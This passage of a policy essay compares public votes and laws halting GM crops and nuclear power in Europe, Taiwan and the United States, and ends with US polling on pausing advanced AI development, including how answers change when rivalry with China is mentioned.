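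Competition alone did not change the EU's rules for transgenic crops, even though three large exporters took the EU to court over them. It did lead to new rules for edited plants, where the argument about risk was weaker and enforcement was harder. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for legal scholars, describes the new rules as the biggest change in three decades.

#### What polls found meanwhile

Most people surveyed about gene-edited food wanted it labeled. In June 2025 the polling firm Civey asked 5,000 Germans whether their agriculture minister should argue for or against continued labeling of food made with "new genetic engineering." VLOG's *German Minister of Agriculture should advocate for labelling of New GMOs* (2025) reports that 79 percent said for and 9 percent said against. VLOG, which represents companies that sell food as GM-free, paid for the survey. In a Danish survey for a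 campaign group, 82 percent opposed deregulation, according to Ekō's *Poll* (2025).

A survey for the investment arm of Bayer, which sells GM seed, found that 56 percent of people worldwide and 47 percent in Europe felt positive about new genomic techniques in farming (AgNavigator's *Public ‘largely supportive’ of new genomic techniques in ag* (2025)).

These results are consistent, because someone can welcome a technique and still want to know when it has been used in their food. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55 percent supported apples with an added gene from wild apples, but only 33 percent supported apples with a gene from another species. Interviewers said both kinds would need less pesticide, which must have raised support for both. The public was already less opposed to the kind of plant that the EU would later exempt, and the majority that clearly lost in 2026 was the one that wanted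 labels.

That majority was easier to ignore because most people gave the issue little attention. EFSA's *Special Eurobarometer 103.3 Food safety* (2025) found that only 37 percent of Europeans had heard of techniques such as genome editing in food production. Respondents who knew of at least one food safety topic could pick up to five that concerned them most, and 9 percent picked genome editing, compared with 39 percent for pesticide residues and 25 percent for GM ingredients. In the Danish survey, 84 percent didn't know that their government supported the change that most of them opposed.

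### The Swiss moratorium

On November 27, 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops and raising GM animals for food. The government and parliament had recommended rejecting it. The measure won 55.7 percent of the vote and a majority in every canton, which put it in the constitution.

The 2005 Swiss vote was a real decision on a unilateral halt. American, Canadian and Argentine farmers had been growing GM crops for nine years, and nobody suggested that they would stop if Switzerland adopted a moratorium. The result is therefore better evidence of unconditional support than any survey answer. But the terms mattered. In 1998, two-thirds of voters had rejected a permanent and much broader ban, which would also have covered GM animals in research and patents on GM plants and animals. The 2005 measure was temporary, did not restrict research and allowed imports of GM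 food. It also required little change from farmers at the time, since none of them grew GM crops commercially.

Parliament has since extended the moratorium five times, first to November 2013 and then to the end of 2017, 2021, 2025 and 2030. These extensions are ordinary law, so they did not need another popular vote. The latest was approved in June 2025 and passed the lower house by 153 votes to 42, Swissinfo reported. The moratorium still does not cover field trials or the sale of GM food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

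The reason for extending the Swiss moratorium has changed. In 2009 the government wanted time for scientific research. The national research program on GM plants reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic engineering, and parliament extended the moratorium anyway. In 2025 the aim was to allow time to write rules for gene-edited plants (Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*). A temporary halt seems to become easier to keep with each extension, because legislators can avoid a difficult decision by extending it again.

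The Swiss moratorium also covers gene-edited plants. The lower house refused to exempt them in 2021, but in 2022 parliament asked the government to propose a way of authorizing new breeding methods according to their risk. Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* reports that the government decided to draft a separate law and planned to send it to parliament in early 2026.

After the EU adopted its law, the industry association scienceindustries warned that Switzerland "risks falling behind" and said the government's draft would make edited plants very hard to use. Opponents of genetic engineering launched a popular initiative in September 2024 to keep it under strict rules (AgbioInvestor's *Swiss GMO Moratorium to be Extended* (2024)). If they collect enough signatures, voters will decide again, this time with the EU as a neighbouring rival.

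### The Maui vote

Seed companies develop new GM varieties in Hawaii because crops grow there all year, so breeders can raise several generations in the time one takes on the mainland. On November 4, 2014, voters in Maui County passed a moratorium on growing or testing any GM crop until a study of health and environmental effects found it safe. The measure was the first citizens' initiative in the county's history.

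Maui County's 2014 initiative for a moratorium on genetically modified organisms passed with about 51 percent of the vote. Its opponents, including Monsanto and Dow AgroSciences, had raised nearly $8 million, more than $175 for each vote cast, according to Ballotpedia's *Maui County Genetically Modified Organism Moratorium Initiative (November 2014)*. Heavy spending by seed companies had helped to defeat Proposition 37 in California two years earlier, but it narrowly failed to defeat the Maui initiative.

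Within days, the companies sued the county, saying the moratorium would cause them and the local economy "immediate and irreparable harm," according to Civil Beat's *Federal Judge Strikes Down Maui County's GMO Farming Moratorium* (2015). The county agreed not to enforce the measure while the case was pending. In June 2015, federal judge Susan Mollway ruled that federal law, state law and the county's own charter all barred the moratorium.

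In November 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the moratorium was invalid, but for narrower reasons. It held that the federal Plant Protection Act expressly bars counties from banning GM plants that federal regulators still control, which include most experimental varieties. Once regulators release a crop for general use, the act no longer blocks local bans. But the court found that Hawaii's farming laws covered the subject so fully that they implicitly barred county rules. The court struck down a ban in Hawaii County for similar reasons, along with pesticide rules on Kauai, according to *Federal Court Says Hawaii Counties Can't Ban GMOs or Pesticides* (2016).

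The majority on Maui lost because it had voted at the wrong level of government. The judges did not decide whether GM crops were dangerous or whether the companies would lose much. Counties in California, Washington and Oregon have kept their bans, according to the Daily Journal's *Rulings impact sustainable food movement*. In Jackson County, Oregon, two-thirds of voters approved a ban in May 2014, and it survived partly because the state had exempted the county from a law against local seed rules. Hawaii's legislature could likewise give its counties power over crops that federal regulators have released from regulation.

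The Maui moratorium never took effect. One campaigner, who had quit her job to work for the measure, told Civil Beat that judges should look for ways to uphold the will of the people.

### Why the European and Swiss limits lasted

Maui's voters had no power over the courts and laws above them. The EU and Switzerland write their own farm laws and control their own borders, so unlike a county, they could decide both what their farmers grew and on what terms a rival's harvest entered their markets.

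Border controls and labels limited the loss from falling behind (r in the two-country payoff model). European farmers who grew ordinary corn did not have to compete in the supermarket with cheaper GM corn flakes, because manufacturers would have had to label the flakes and retailers didn't want them. In 1999, several large chains, including Sainsbury's in Britain, Carrefour in France and Migros in Switzerland, worked together to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

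Shoppers could easily give up the first GM crops, which saved farmers work or pesticide but did not taste better or cost visibly less. The EU kept importing GM crops for animal feed, where they did lower costs. A European pig farmer could use the same GM soybeans as an American one and sell the pork without a GM label.

The limits also created businesses that wanted to keep them. Producers who advertise food as GM-free can charge more only if GM crops stay out of their fields and supply chains. When the Swiss lower house voted in 2021 to extend the moratorium, VLOG called it good news for the whole European GM-free sector and said genetic engineering did not fit with alpine cheese (VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium*). Swiss farmers' organizations had backed the moratorium in the 2005 vote. Opposition to a technology lasts longer when some producers profit from doing without it. Neither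 the nuclear freeze nor the pause on AI had such a group behind it.

Finally, people mostly feared local harms, such as unsafe food, pollen drifting into a neighbor's field and damage to wild plants. A Swiss farmer who believes in these harms avoids them by keeping GM crops out of Switzerland, whatever farmers in Iowa do. In the model, l is large and s is small, so halting makes sense even if other countries continue.

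### The case that the limits were a mistake

This reasoning depends on beliefs about harm that most scientific reviews do not support. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 25 years of EU-funded research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventional ones. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about food safety in 2016. If these reviews are right, l was close to zero, and Europeans gave up the benefits of GM crops for almost nothing in return.

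Critics also find the rules inconsistent. Breeders have long used radiation to cause random mutations in plants, and the resulting crops need no GM approval. Verfassungsblog argues that the safety record doesn't justify regulating precise edits more strictly than random mutations. This argument is hard to rebut on grounds of risk alone, though people who object to corporate control of seeds or to interfering with nature may have reasons that safety studies don't address.

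Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and estimated that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22 percent, raised farmers' profits by 68 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries than in rich ones, and larger for insect-resistant crops than for weedkiller-tolerant ones. European farmers, who already had high yields and good pest control, would probably have gained less than the average. The Swiss research program expected only modest economic benefits from the crops then available.

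Some of the harm fell on people who had no vote in Europe. American farmers lost sales, and the United States argued that European policy spread unjustified fear of GM food to other countries. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM corn during a food shortage, partly because its government worried about losing exports to Europe. Higher yields in Europe could also have reduced the pressure to clear land elsewhere. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) estimated that growing GM crops in the EU could have cut greenhouse gases by the equivalent of 7.5 percent of the EU's farm emissions. They assumed that yields would have risen in Europe roughly as they did elsewhere, which is uncertain for the reasons just given.

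Europe also lost research. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for the European market, citing a lack of acceptance by consumers, farmers and politicians. Falling behind hurt a few scientists and one company's investments, but most voters would never have noticed.

Switzerland's environment minister, Albert Rösti, defended the repeated extensions by saying that transgenic crops had not delivered what their developers promised, according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*. Given Klümper and Qaim's averages, this claim is too broad for the world as a whole, but it is fair for Switzerland, where the available crops solved few local problems. The same claim will be harder to make about edited plants if breeders succeed with the low-gluten wheat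 and drought-tolerant crops they are now developing, because shoppers and farmers would then know which benefits they were going without.

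## Votes and laws against nuclear power

Countries trade electricity, so one can close its own nuclear plants and still buy nuclear power from a neighbor. Since 1978, voters in several countries have decided whether to open, keep or build nuclear plants at home. These were votes on unilateral halts, because nobody expected France to close its reactors if Italy or Switzerland did. The table lists the main decisions, including Germany's, which parliament made without a popular vote.

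| Country | Decision | Result | Legal force | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1978 vote on opening the first plant | 50.5% against | Binding | Ban, in the constitution since 1999 |
| Sweden | 1980 vote on how to phase out nuclear power | No option won a majority | Advisory | Six reactors running, new ones legal |
| Italy | 1987 votes to repeal three provisions | 72–81% for repeal | Binding | All plants closed by 1990 |
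| Italy | 2011 vote to repeal a law allowing new plants | 94% for repeal | Binding | Government is to write rules for new plants |
| Switzerland | 1990 vote on a ten-year halt to new plants | 54.5% in favor | Binding | Expired in 2000 |
| Switzerland | 2017 vote on an energy law banning new plants | 58% in favor | Binding | Ban in force, vote on lifting it in February 2027 |
| Germany | 2011 law closing all plants by the end of 2022 | 513–79 in parliament | Binding | No reactors since April 2023 |
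| Taiwan | 2025 vote on running the last plant again | 74% in favor, but turnout too low | None | Plant closed, 2026 vote against the phase-out |

### Austria's finished plant

Austria began building its first nuclear plant in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream from Vienna. In 1976 the government started a campaign to explain the benefits of nuclear power, but the campaign set off a public argument, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky then let voters decide on a law allowing the plant to start.

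On November 5, 1978, 1,606,777 people voted against the law and 1,576,709 voted for it. If about 15,000 opponents had voted the other way, the plant would have opened. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted no to get rid of him. The result is therefore weak evidence that most Austrians opposed nuclear power. Kreisky stayed, and his party won an absolute majority the following year.

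Even so, the vote led to one of the strictest limits on any technology. In December 1978 Austria's parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity. The Zwentendorf plant had cost about 5.2 billion schillings, or roughly €1.4 billion in today's money, and it never ran. A coal and gas power station nearby replaced it.

Some politicians tried to reverse the ban in the following years, but they largely gave up after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In 1997 parliament voted unanimously to keep the country free of nuclear power, and two years later it put the ban in the constitution. Voters had been almost evenly divided, but no party now wanted to challenge the policy. The ban was easier to keep because Zwentendorf would have supplied only about a tenth of Austria's electricity, and most of the rest came from hydropower.

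### Sweden's slow exit

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on March 23, 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three options on the ballot would phase out nuclear power, so nobody could vote to keep it indefinitely.

Options 1 and 2 would let Sweden finish and use 12 reactors, then close them at a pace that protected jobs and welfare. Option 2 also called for public ownership of large power plants. Option 3 would stop the expansion and close the six reactors already running within ten years. Option 2 won 39.1 percent of the votes, option 3 won 38.7 percent and option 1 won 18.9 percent, while the rest were blank.

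Both opponents and supporters of nuclear power could cite the result of Sweden's referendum, because every option led to an exit but 58 percent of voters had chosen to double the number of reactors first. The vote was advisory, but the parties had promised to respect it, and parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. By 1985 Sweden had 12 reactors.

In 1987, after Chernobyl, Sweden's parliament made it illegal even to draw up plans for a new reactor. The law stayed in force until 2006. But the government closed only two reactors, both at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005. In 2009 the governing parties agreed to allow replacements for existing reactors, and parliament narrowly approved this in 2010. The last reactor was supposed to close that year, but ten were still running.

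Swedish utilities closed four more reactors between 2015 and 2020, twice as many as the phase-out policy had closed, mainly because electricity prices were low and the state taxed reactors heavily. In June 2023 the government changed its 2045 target from fully renewable to "fossil-free" electricity, which allows nuclear power. It has since removed the limits on the number and location of reactors and offered state support for new ones. The six remaining reactors produce about 30 percent of the country's electricity.

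Sweden's halt failed partly because its deadline was so far away. Voters in 1980 accepted a burden that would fall on other people thirty years later, and politicians closer to the deadline had strong reasons to postpone it.

### Italy's two votes

Italians can repeal a law by referendum, but the result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes. On November 8, 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, they voted on three provisions on nuclear power. One let a committee of ministers choose sites for plants if the regions failed to, another rewarded towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants, and the third allowed the state electricity company to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Turnout was 65 percent, and large majorities voted to repeal all three.

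Although none of these questions was about closing a plant, the government treated the result as a verdict on the technology and had closed every plant in the country by 1990. It did more than the majority had formally voted for, probably because politicians, like the public, had seen the polls and the accident.

In 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's government called the closure of Italy's nuclear plants a "terrible mistake" that had cost more than €50 billion. It proposed up to ten new reactors to help raise nuclear power's share of electricity to about 25 percent by 2030. Opponents forced a referendum on the law allowing new plants, and the vote happened to fall in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The government suspended its plans and repealed part of the law to make the referendum unnecessary, but the courts let the vote go ahead.

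About 94 percent voted for repeal. That figure overstates opposition to nuclear power, because Italians who want to keep a law often stay home to keep turnout below half. But turnout passed half, so roughly one in two eligible voters must have voted to stop the plants.

An Italian repeal referendum removes a law but doesn't prevent parliament from passing another one later. On September 23, 2026, the Senate gave final approval to a return to nuclear power by 81 votes to 51, after the lower house had backed it by 155 to 86, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). The law gives the government 12 months to write detailed rules meant to cut emissions, secure supplies, limit costs and keep industry competitive. It does not authorize any plant or choose any site, so the halt that began in 1987 is still in effect, though parliament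 no longer supports it.

### Eight Swiss votes before and after two accidents

Swiss voters have considered limits on nuclear power so often that their votes can be compared almost like a series of polls.

| Date | Proposal | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| February 1979 | Require local consent for new plants | 48.8% |
| September 1984 | Ban new plants | 45.0% |
| September 1990 | Halt new plants for ten years | 54.5% |
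| September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47.1% |
| May 2003 | Extend the halt for another ten years | 41.6% |
| May 2003 | Phase out nuclear power | 33.7% |
| November 2016 | Close every plant after 45 years | 45.8% |
| May 2017 | Energy law with a ban on new plants | 58.2% |

Support for stopping new plants rose by almost 10 points between 1984 and 1990. Chernobyl probably explains part of the rise, but the 1990 proposal was also milder because it was temporary. Support for giving up nuclear power altogether, voted on the same day in 1990, was about 7 points lower than support for the halt. By 2003, 17 years had passed without a major accident, and support for both kinds of proposal had dropped by about 13 points.

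Switzerland's 1990 moratorium had full constitutional force but stopped little work, so it barely counts as a binding limit. Developers had abandoned a planned plant at Kaiseraugst, near Basel, in 1988 after two decades of protests, and no other project was close to construction.

The later ban did stop planned construction, because electricity companies had applied in 2008 to build three new plants. The government suspended the applications within days of the Fukushima accident and decided in May 2011 not to replace the existing reactors. Voters approved the ban in 2017 as part of a law that also subsidized renewable energy, so some of the 58 percent who voted for it may have cared more about the subsidies. The law let existing plants run for as long as they were safe. Six months earlier, voters had rejected fixed closing dates, which would have made the halt far more expensive.

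In June 2026 the Swiss parliament voted to lift the ban on new nuclear plants (Swissinfo, *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power*, 2026). The Greens, the Socialists and others collected more than 131,000 signatures to force a referendum. Voters will decide on February 28, 2027, according to the opposing campaign (Nein zu neuen AKW, *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027*, 2026).

A survey of 1,015 voters in March and April 2026 found 50 percent in favor of lifting the ban and 44 percent against. The electricity industry's association paid for the survey, according to *Atomkraft*, a report by the Swiss public broadcaster SRF. If surveys still overstate support for the anti-nuclear side, as Funk found they did after the 1990 and 2003 votes, the supporters of new plants are further ahead than they appear. But most people answered before the campaign started, and a 6-point lead can easily disappear.

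### Germany's exit without a referendum

Germany has no national referendums on ordinary laws, so its exit from nuclear power depended on elections and coalitions. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the electricity companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and a 2002 law banned new plants and limited how much electricity each existing plant could still produce. In the fall of 2010, Angela Merkel's center-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, even though most Germans opposed the extension in polls.

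Merkel reversed her position within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and ordered a three-month shutdown of the oldest reactors. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. On June 30, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

Germany's 2011 decision to exit nuclear power restored a policy that had been law for eight years and that most Germans had not wanted to abandon, though with a later deadline for some plants. Panic over the accident in Japan was not the only cause. In June 2011, the pollster Infratest dimap found 54 percent in favor of the exit and 43 percent against, a smaller majority than in the parliamentary vote.

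By the time Germany's last reactors were due to close, public opinion had turned against closing them on schedule. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut its gas deliveries to Germany, and prices soared. That August, an Infratest dimap poll found that only 15 percent wanted to keep to the deadline, while 41 percent wanted to run the remaining reactors a few months longer and 41 percent wanted to use nuclear power for the long term. The government briefly extended the deadline and closed the last three reactors on April 15, 2023. At the time, 59 percent considered the closure wrong and 34 percent considered it right.

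The exit survived this change of opinion because reversing it would have taken a lot of work. The companies had stopped ordering fuel, training operators and investing in the plants, and the government owed them about €2.4 billion under a 2021 settlement over the early closures. A majority for reopening the plants also matters less as workers dismantle them. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in May 2025, has called the exit a mistake, but that October demolition crews blew up the cooling towers of the former Gundremmingen plant.

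### Taiwan's closure against the vote

Nuclear power has divided Taiwan's parties since the 1980s. The Kuomintang (KMT) built all six reactors during its authoritarian rule. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) opposed them from its founding in 1986, partly for environmental reasons and partly to challenge the KMT's way of developing the economy, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026).

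After winning the 2016 election, Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party passed a law requiring all reactors to close by 2025. In November 2018, 59 percent of voters chose to remove that deadline, and it was removed from the law. The reactors still closed as their 40-year licenses expired. The economy minister had said in January 2019 that the government would not extend the licenses, citing strong public objection. Even without the deadline, the government could halt nuclear power just by refusing permits, as with GM crops in Europe.

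The minister was right about public objection to at least some projects. In December 2021, 53 percent of voters rejected a proposal to finish a partly built fourth plant. People may want to keep an old plant running without wanting a new one.

Taiwan's last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed in May 2025. On August 23, Taiwan held a referendum on whether the plant should run again if regulators found it safe. Of the valid votes, 74 percent were yes, but the proposal failed because a referendum in Taiwan also needs yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters. The 4.3 million yes votes came from 22 percent of eligible voters, about 660,000 votes too few.

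On November 28, 2026, voters passed a KMT proposal to use nuclear power "to revitalise the economy" and abolish the phase-out policy, with 62 percent in favor, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The share in favor was 12 points lower than in 2025, but the number of yes votes was much higher, at 7.4 million. Local elections on the same day brought out many more people on both sides, and the number of no votes tripled.

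Few of these voters had heard much debate. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist, told the Associated Press that he had hardly seen the issue in the campaign and thought the KMT had used it to mobilize its supporters (ABC News, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026). The question put to voters mentioned a benefit, economic revival, but no drawbacks. The result probably shows the direction of opinion better than its strength.

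The vote alone does not restart any reactors. The cabinet said nuclear power could return only if it was safe, there was a solution for the waste and society agreed. But President Lai Ching-te, also of the DPP, had already said he would not rule nuclear power out. In September 2026 the regulator finished reviewing the state power company's restart plan for Maanshan, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The plant could run again in about two years.

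Low turnout also invalidated a referendum in Lithuania in 2008. Of those who cast valid votes, 91 percent wanted to keep the Ignalina nuclear plant running, but only 48 percent of the electorate took part, short of the required half. The government would have struggled to carry out the result anyway, because it had promised to close the Soviet-designed plant in order to join the European Union. After the plant closed in 2009, Lithuania depended heavily on electricity from Russia. Even so, 65 percent voted in 2012 against building a new plant. The vote was advisory, but the plant was not built.

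### Local votes in the United States

American states and cities have also limited nuclear power. In 1976 California's legislature barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Electricity companies sued, arguing that federal law overrode the rule. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because California had defended it on economic grounds. Federal law reserves decisions about nuclear safety to the federal government but lets states decide whether a plant makes economic sense. Maui's voters later lost a similar argument over genetically modified crops, partly because a county has less power than a state.

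In June 1989, about 53 percent of voters in Sacramento chose to close Rancho Seco, a nuclear plant owned by the city's public electricity company. It shut down the next day. The voters were also the plant's owners and customers, so no other government or company had to agree. They gave up little, because the plant often broke down and its power was expensive.

### What accidents and energy crises did to support

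The Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents both quickly reduced support for nuclear power. After Chernobyl, the share of West Germans who opposed new plants rose from just under half to more than four in five. After Fukushima, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries for their current view of nuclear power and their view before the accident. Support fell from 57 to 49 percent, and opposition rose from 32 to 43 percent. People remember their past opinions poorly, so the true change may have been larger or smaller.

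In Japan, the same survey found that support for nuclear power fell from 62 to 39 percent. The country shut all its reactors for inspection and ran almost entirely without them between 2012 and 2015. It held no national referendum, and later governments restarted reactors while most people polled were still opposed. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun did not find a majority in favor of restarts until February 2023, after a year of high energy prices, when 51 percent were in favor and 42 percent were opposed.

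Public support for nuclear power usually recovers if there is no new accident. Across the EU, it rose from 37 percent in 2005 to 44 percent in 2008, according to the Eurobarometer, as people worried more about climate change and Russian gas. Fukushima interrupted this recovery, and the 2022 energy crisis restarted it. In Sweden, support for building new reactors rose from about 43 percent in 2019 to 59 percent in late 2022. The rise began before the crisis, so high prices can't be the only cause.

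In a Swiss survey for the electricity industry, support for the popular initiative that led parliament to reconsider the ban rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026. For the first time since the survey series began in 2022, half of respondents preferred one new nuclear plant to many additional renewable installations. Secure supply was the top priority for 45 percent, ahead of climate protection and prices. The political scientist Urs Bieri, whose institute ran the survey, told SRF that people still doubted whether nuclear power was safe and that the country was still split in half.

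The timing of a vote matters a great deal. Italy voted 19 months after Chernobyl and three months after Fukushima. If Berlusconi's law had come to a vote in 2010, it might well have survived. A halt adopted just after an accident can outlast the fear that produced it, as Italy's did, because restarting an industry takes much longer than closing it.

### Whether voters or governments moved first

In Austria, public opinion turned against nuclear power before policy did. All the major decisions up to 1978 had favored nuclear power, until protests and then a vote stopped it. Public pressure also led to the Swiss moratorium of 1990, through a citizens' initiative that the government had advised voters to reject. In both countries, a majority had a legal way to bypass ministers who disagreed.

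Italy's 1987 vote is harder to classify because Chernobyl had turned the public and much of the political class against nuclear power at about the same time. Ministers then went further than the ballot questions. In 2011, by contrast, voters overruled a government that had spent three years preparing to build nuclear plants.

In Switzerland after Fukushima and in Taiwan after 2016, the government acted against nuclear power first. Swiss voters later confirmed their government's choice. Taiwanese voters disagreed with theirs, but the government continued its policy for seven more years. Without a popular vote, Belgium's parliament passed a law in 2003 to close the country's reactors by 2025, then repealed it in May 2025 before all the reactors had closed.

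Germany's government went against majority opinion when it extended the reactors' lives in 2010, sided with the majority when it passed the exit law in 2011, and went against the majority again when it closed the last reactors under the same law in 2023. A poll taken at only one of these moments would be a misleading guide to whether the exit was democratic.

### Competition over prices and supply

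The rivals in these cases were mostly neighbors selling electricity. A country that closed its plants might pay more for power, lose factories to countries with cheaper power or rely on imports at difficult moments, but having fewer reactors than a neighbor did not put it at risk of losing a war. Civil reactors can contribute to a weapons program, but Austria, Sweden, Italy, Switzerland and Germany had all joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before these decisions.

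Austria could rely on hydropower and on electricity from its neighbors, several of which have nuclear plants. Italy has imported roughly a seventh of its electricity in recent years, much of it from France and Switzerland. In effect, Italians kept using nuclear power while refusing to produce it, much as European farmers feed their animals imported GM soybeans. France earned about €5 billion from its record electricity exports in 2024.

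Critics call this hypocritical, and it leaves some of the danger in place. Fallout from Chernobyl reached all five of these European countries, and the Czech plant at Temelín is only about 60 kilometers from Austria. But closing a plant at home removes the risk of the accident that would do the most damage there. In terms of the two-country payoff model, a country loses little by falling behind, so it can sensibly halt alone.

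#### How the costs grew

Switzerland generates just under 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. In the winter of 2025–26 it still had to import about 6.8 terawatt-hours, a fifth of what it used that season, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Supporters of new plants argue that this gap will widen as the old plants close. Opponents reply that solar panels already produced more than 2 terawatt-hours that winter and that spending money on reactors would slow the expansion of solar power.

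Electricity imports are also least reliable when everyone needs them. In 2022, while Russia was cutting gas deliveries, about half of France's reactors were out of service for repairs and maintenance. That year, France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in four decades. A neighbor that had counted on French nuclear power had to pay very high prices for the alternatives.

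Climate targets created an argument against closing nuclear plants that voters in 1978 and 1980 had hardly considered. Nuclear plants emit almost no carbon dioxide when they run, and countries that closed them usually burned more coal or gas, at least for a while. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) compared Germany's electricity system after 2011 with an estimate of how it would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The researchers estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, and concluded that the exit made sense only if policymakers greatly overestimated the danger of an accident.

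Defenders of Germany's nuclear exit argue that it gave the country a reason to build wind and solar power faster, so coal use would eventually fall further than it would have otherwise. German coal generation fell to its lowest level in decades in 2023, the year the last reactors closed. Nobody can know how much renewable power Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors running, but they would have replaced some of the remaining coal.

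Taiwan faced the greatest risk because its grid is not connected to any other country's. It replaced nuclear power largely with imported natural gas, and it can store only a couple of weeks' supply. By the end of August 2026, rising fuel prices had pushed the state power company's gas costs more than NT$70 billion (US$2.15 billion) above their prewar level, and business groups were pressing for a nuclear restart (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*). The KMT also argued that chipmakers and AI companies needed more reliable power.

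Taiwan is also the case in which military rivalry matters most. China claims the island, whose fuel arrives by ship, and could try to blockade it. A reactor can run for about a year and a half on one load of fuel, so a unilateral halt was a much greater risk for Taiwan than for Austria, which had friendly neighbors with spare power.

Rising fuel prices have weakened several halts, but the cost of building reactors helps keep them in place. France's newest reactor, at Flamanville, started delivering power in December 2024, 12 years late and at about four times its original budget. The head of production at the Swiss electricity company BKW said in October 2026 that new plants were not realistic in Switzerland under current conditions, according to Nein zu neuen AKW. She expected a plant to cost near the upper end of estimates that run from 10 billion to 40 billion francs. If Swiss voters lift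 the ban in February, companies might still not build any plants unless the state pays.

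## What polls on pausing AI find when China is mentioned

If the United States halted work on advanced AI, it might fall behind China, its main rival, in weapons as well as in business. It also couldn't rely on China to supply the technology it had given up, whereas a country that closes its nuclear plants can usually buy electricity from a neighbor. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage.

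Pollsters have asked Americans about slowing or pausing AI many times since the open letter of March 2023. Most questions name no rival. Those that mention China, or the risk of falling behind, usually ask about rules or caution rather than a halt. Large majorities favor restraint in both kinds of question, but neither kind shows how many Americans would want their country to halt alone.

### Polls that name no rival

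In July and August 2025, the polling company Verasight told 1,509 American adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place." According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 percent favored the idea, 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent weren't sure. Supporters also felt more strongly than opponents, with 36 percent of the sample strongly in favor and 5 percent strongly against.

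Verasight sponsored the survey itself, so no campaign group influenced the question. But the only experts the question mentioned wanted a pause, which is what critics disliked about YouGov's first question in 2023. It also didn't say which countries would pause.

A few weeks later, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third must have supported both, although a company can't do both at once. Many respondents were probably endorsing caution in general rather than choosing a policy.

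Roussel and colleagues cite a figure of 64 percent as evidence of public concern, which matches the responses to a different question in this survey. On that question, 30 percent thought that companies should never develop "superhuman" AI, and another 34 percent thought that companies should develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe.

In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. The news site Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans. Respondents gave a single answer for both measures,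 so the result doesn't show how many would support the pause alone.

#### When people can choose something milder

Two other polls that month gave people alternatives to a pause. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which 48 percent agreed that AI had become so advanced that development should pause. Others thought companies should keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 preferred a pause by 58 to 28 percent, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44 to 40 percent.

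In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adults chose among four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down.

| Poll | Choices offered | Chose a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause and a superintelligence ban | 68% |
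| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Favor or oppose a pause | 67% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, or continue because of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down or one of two other options | 30% |

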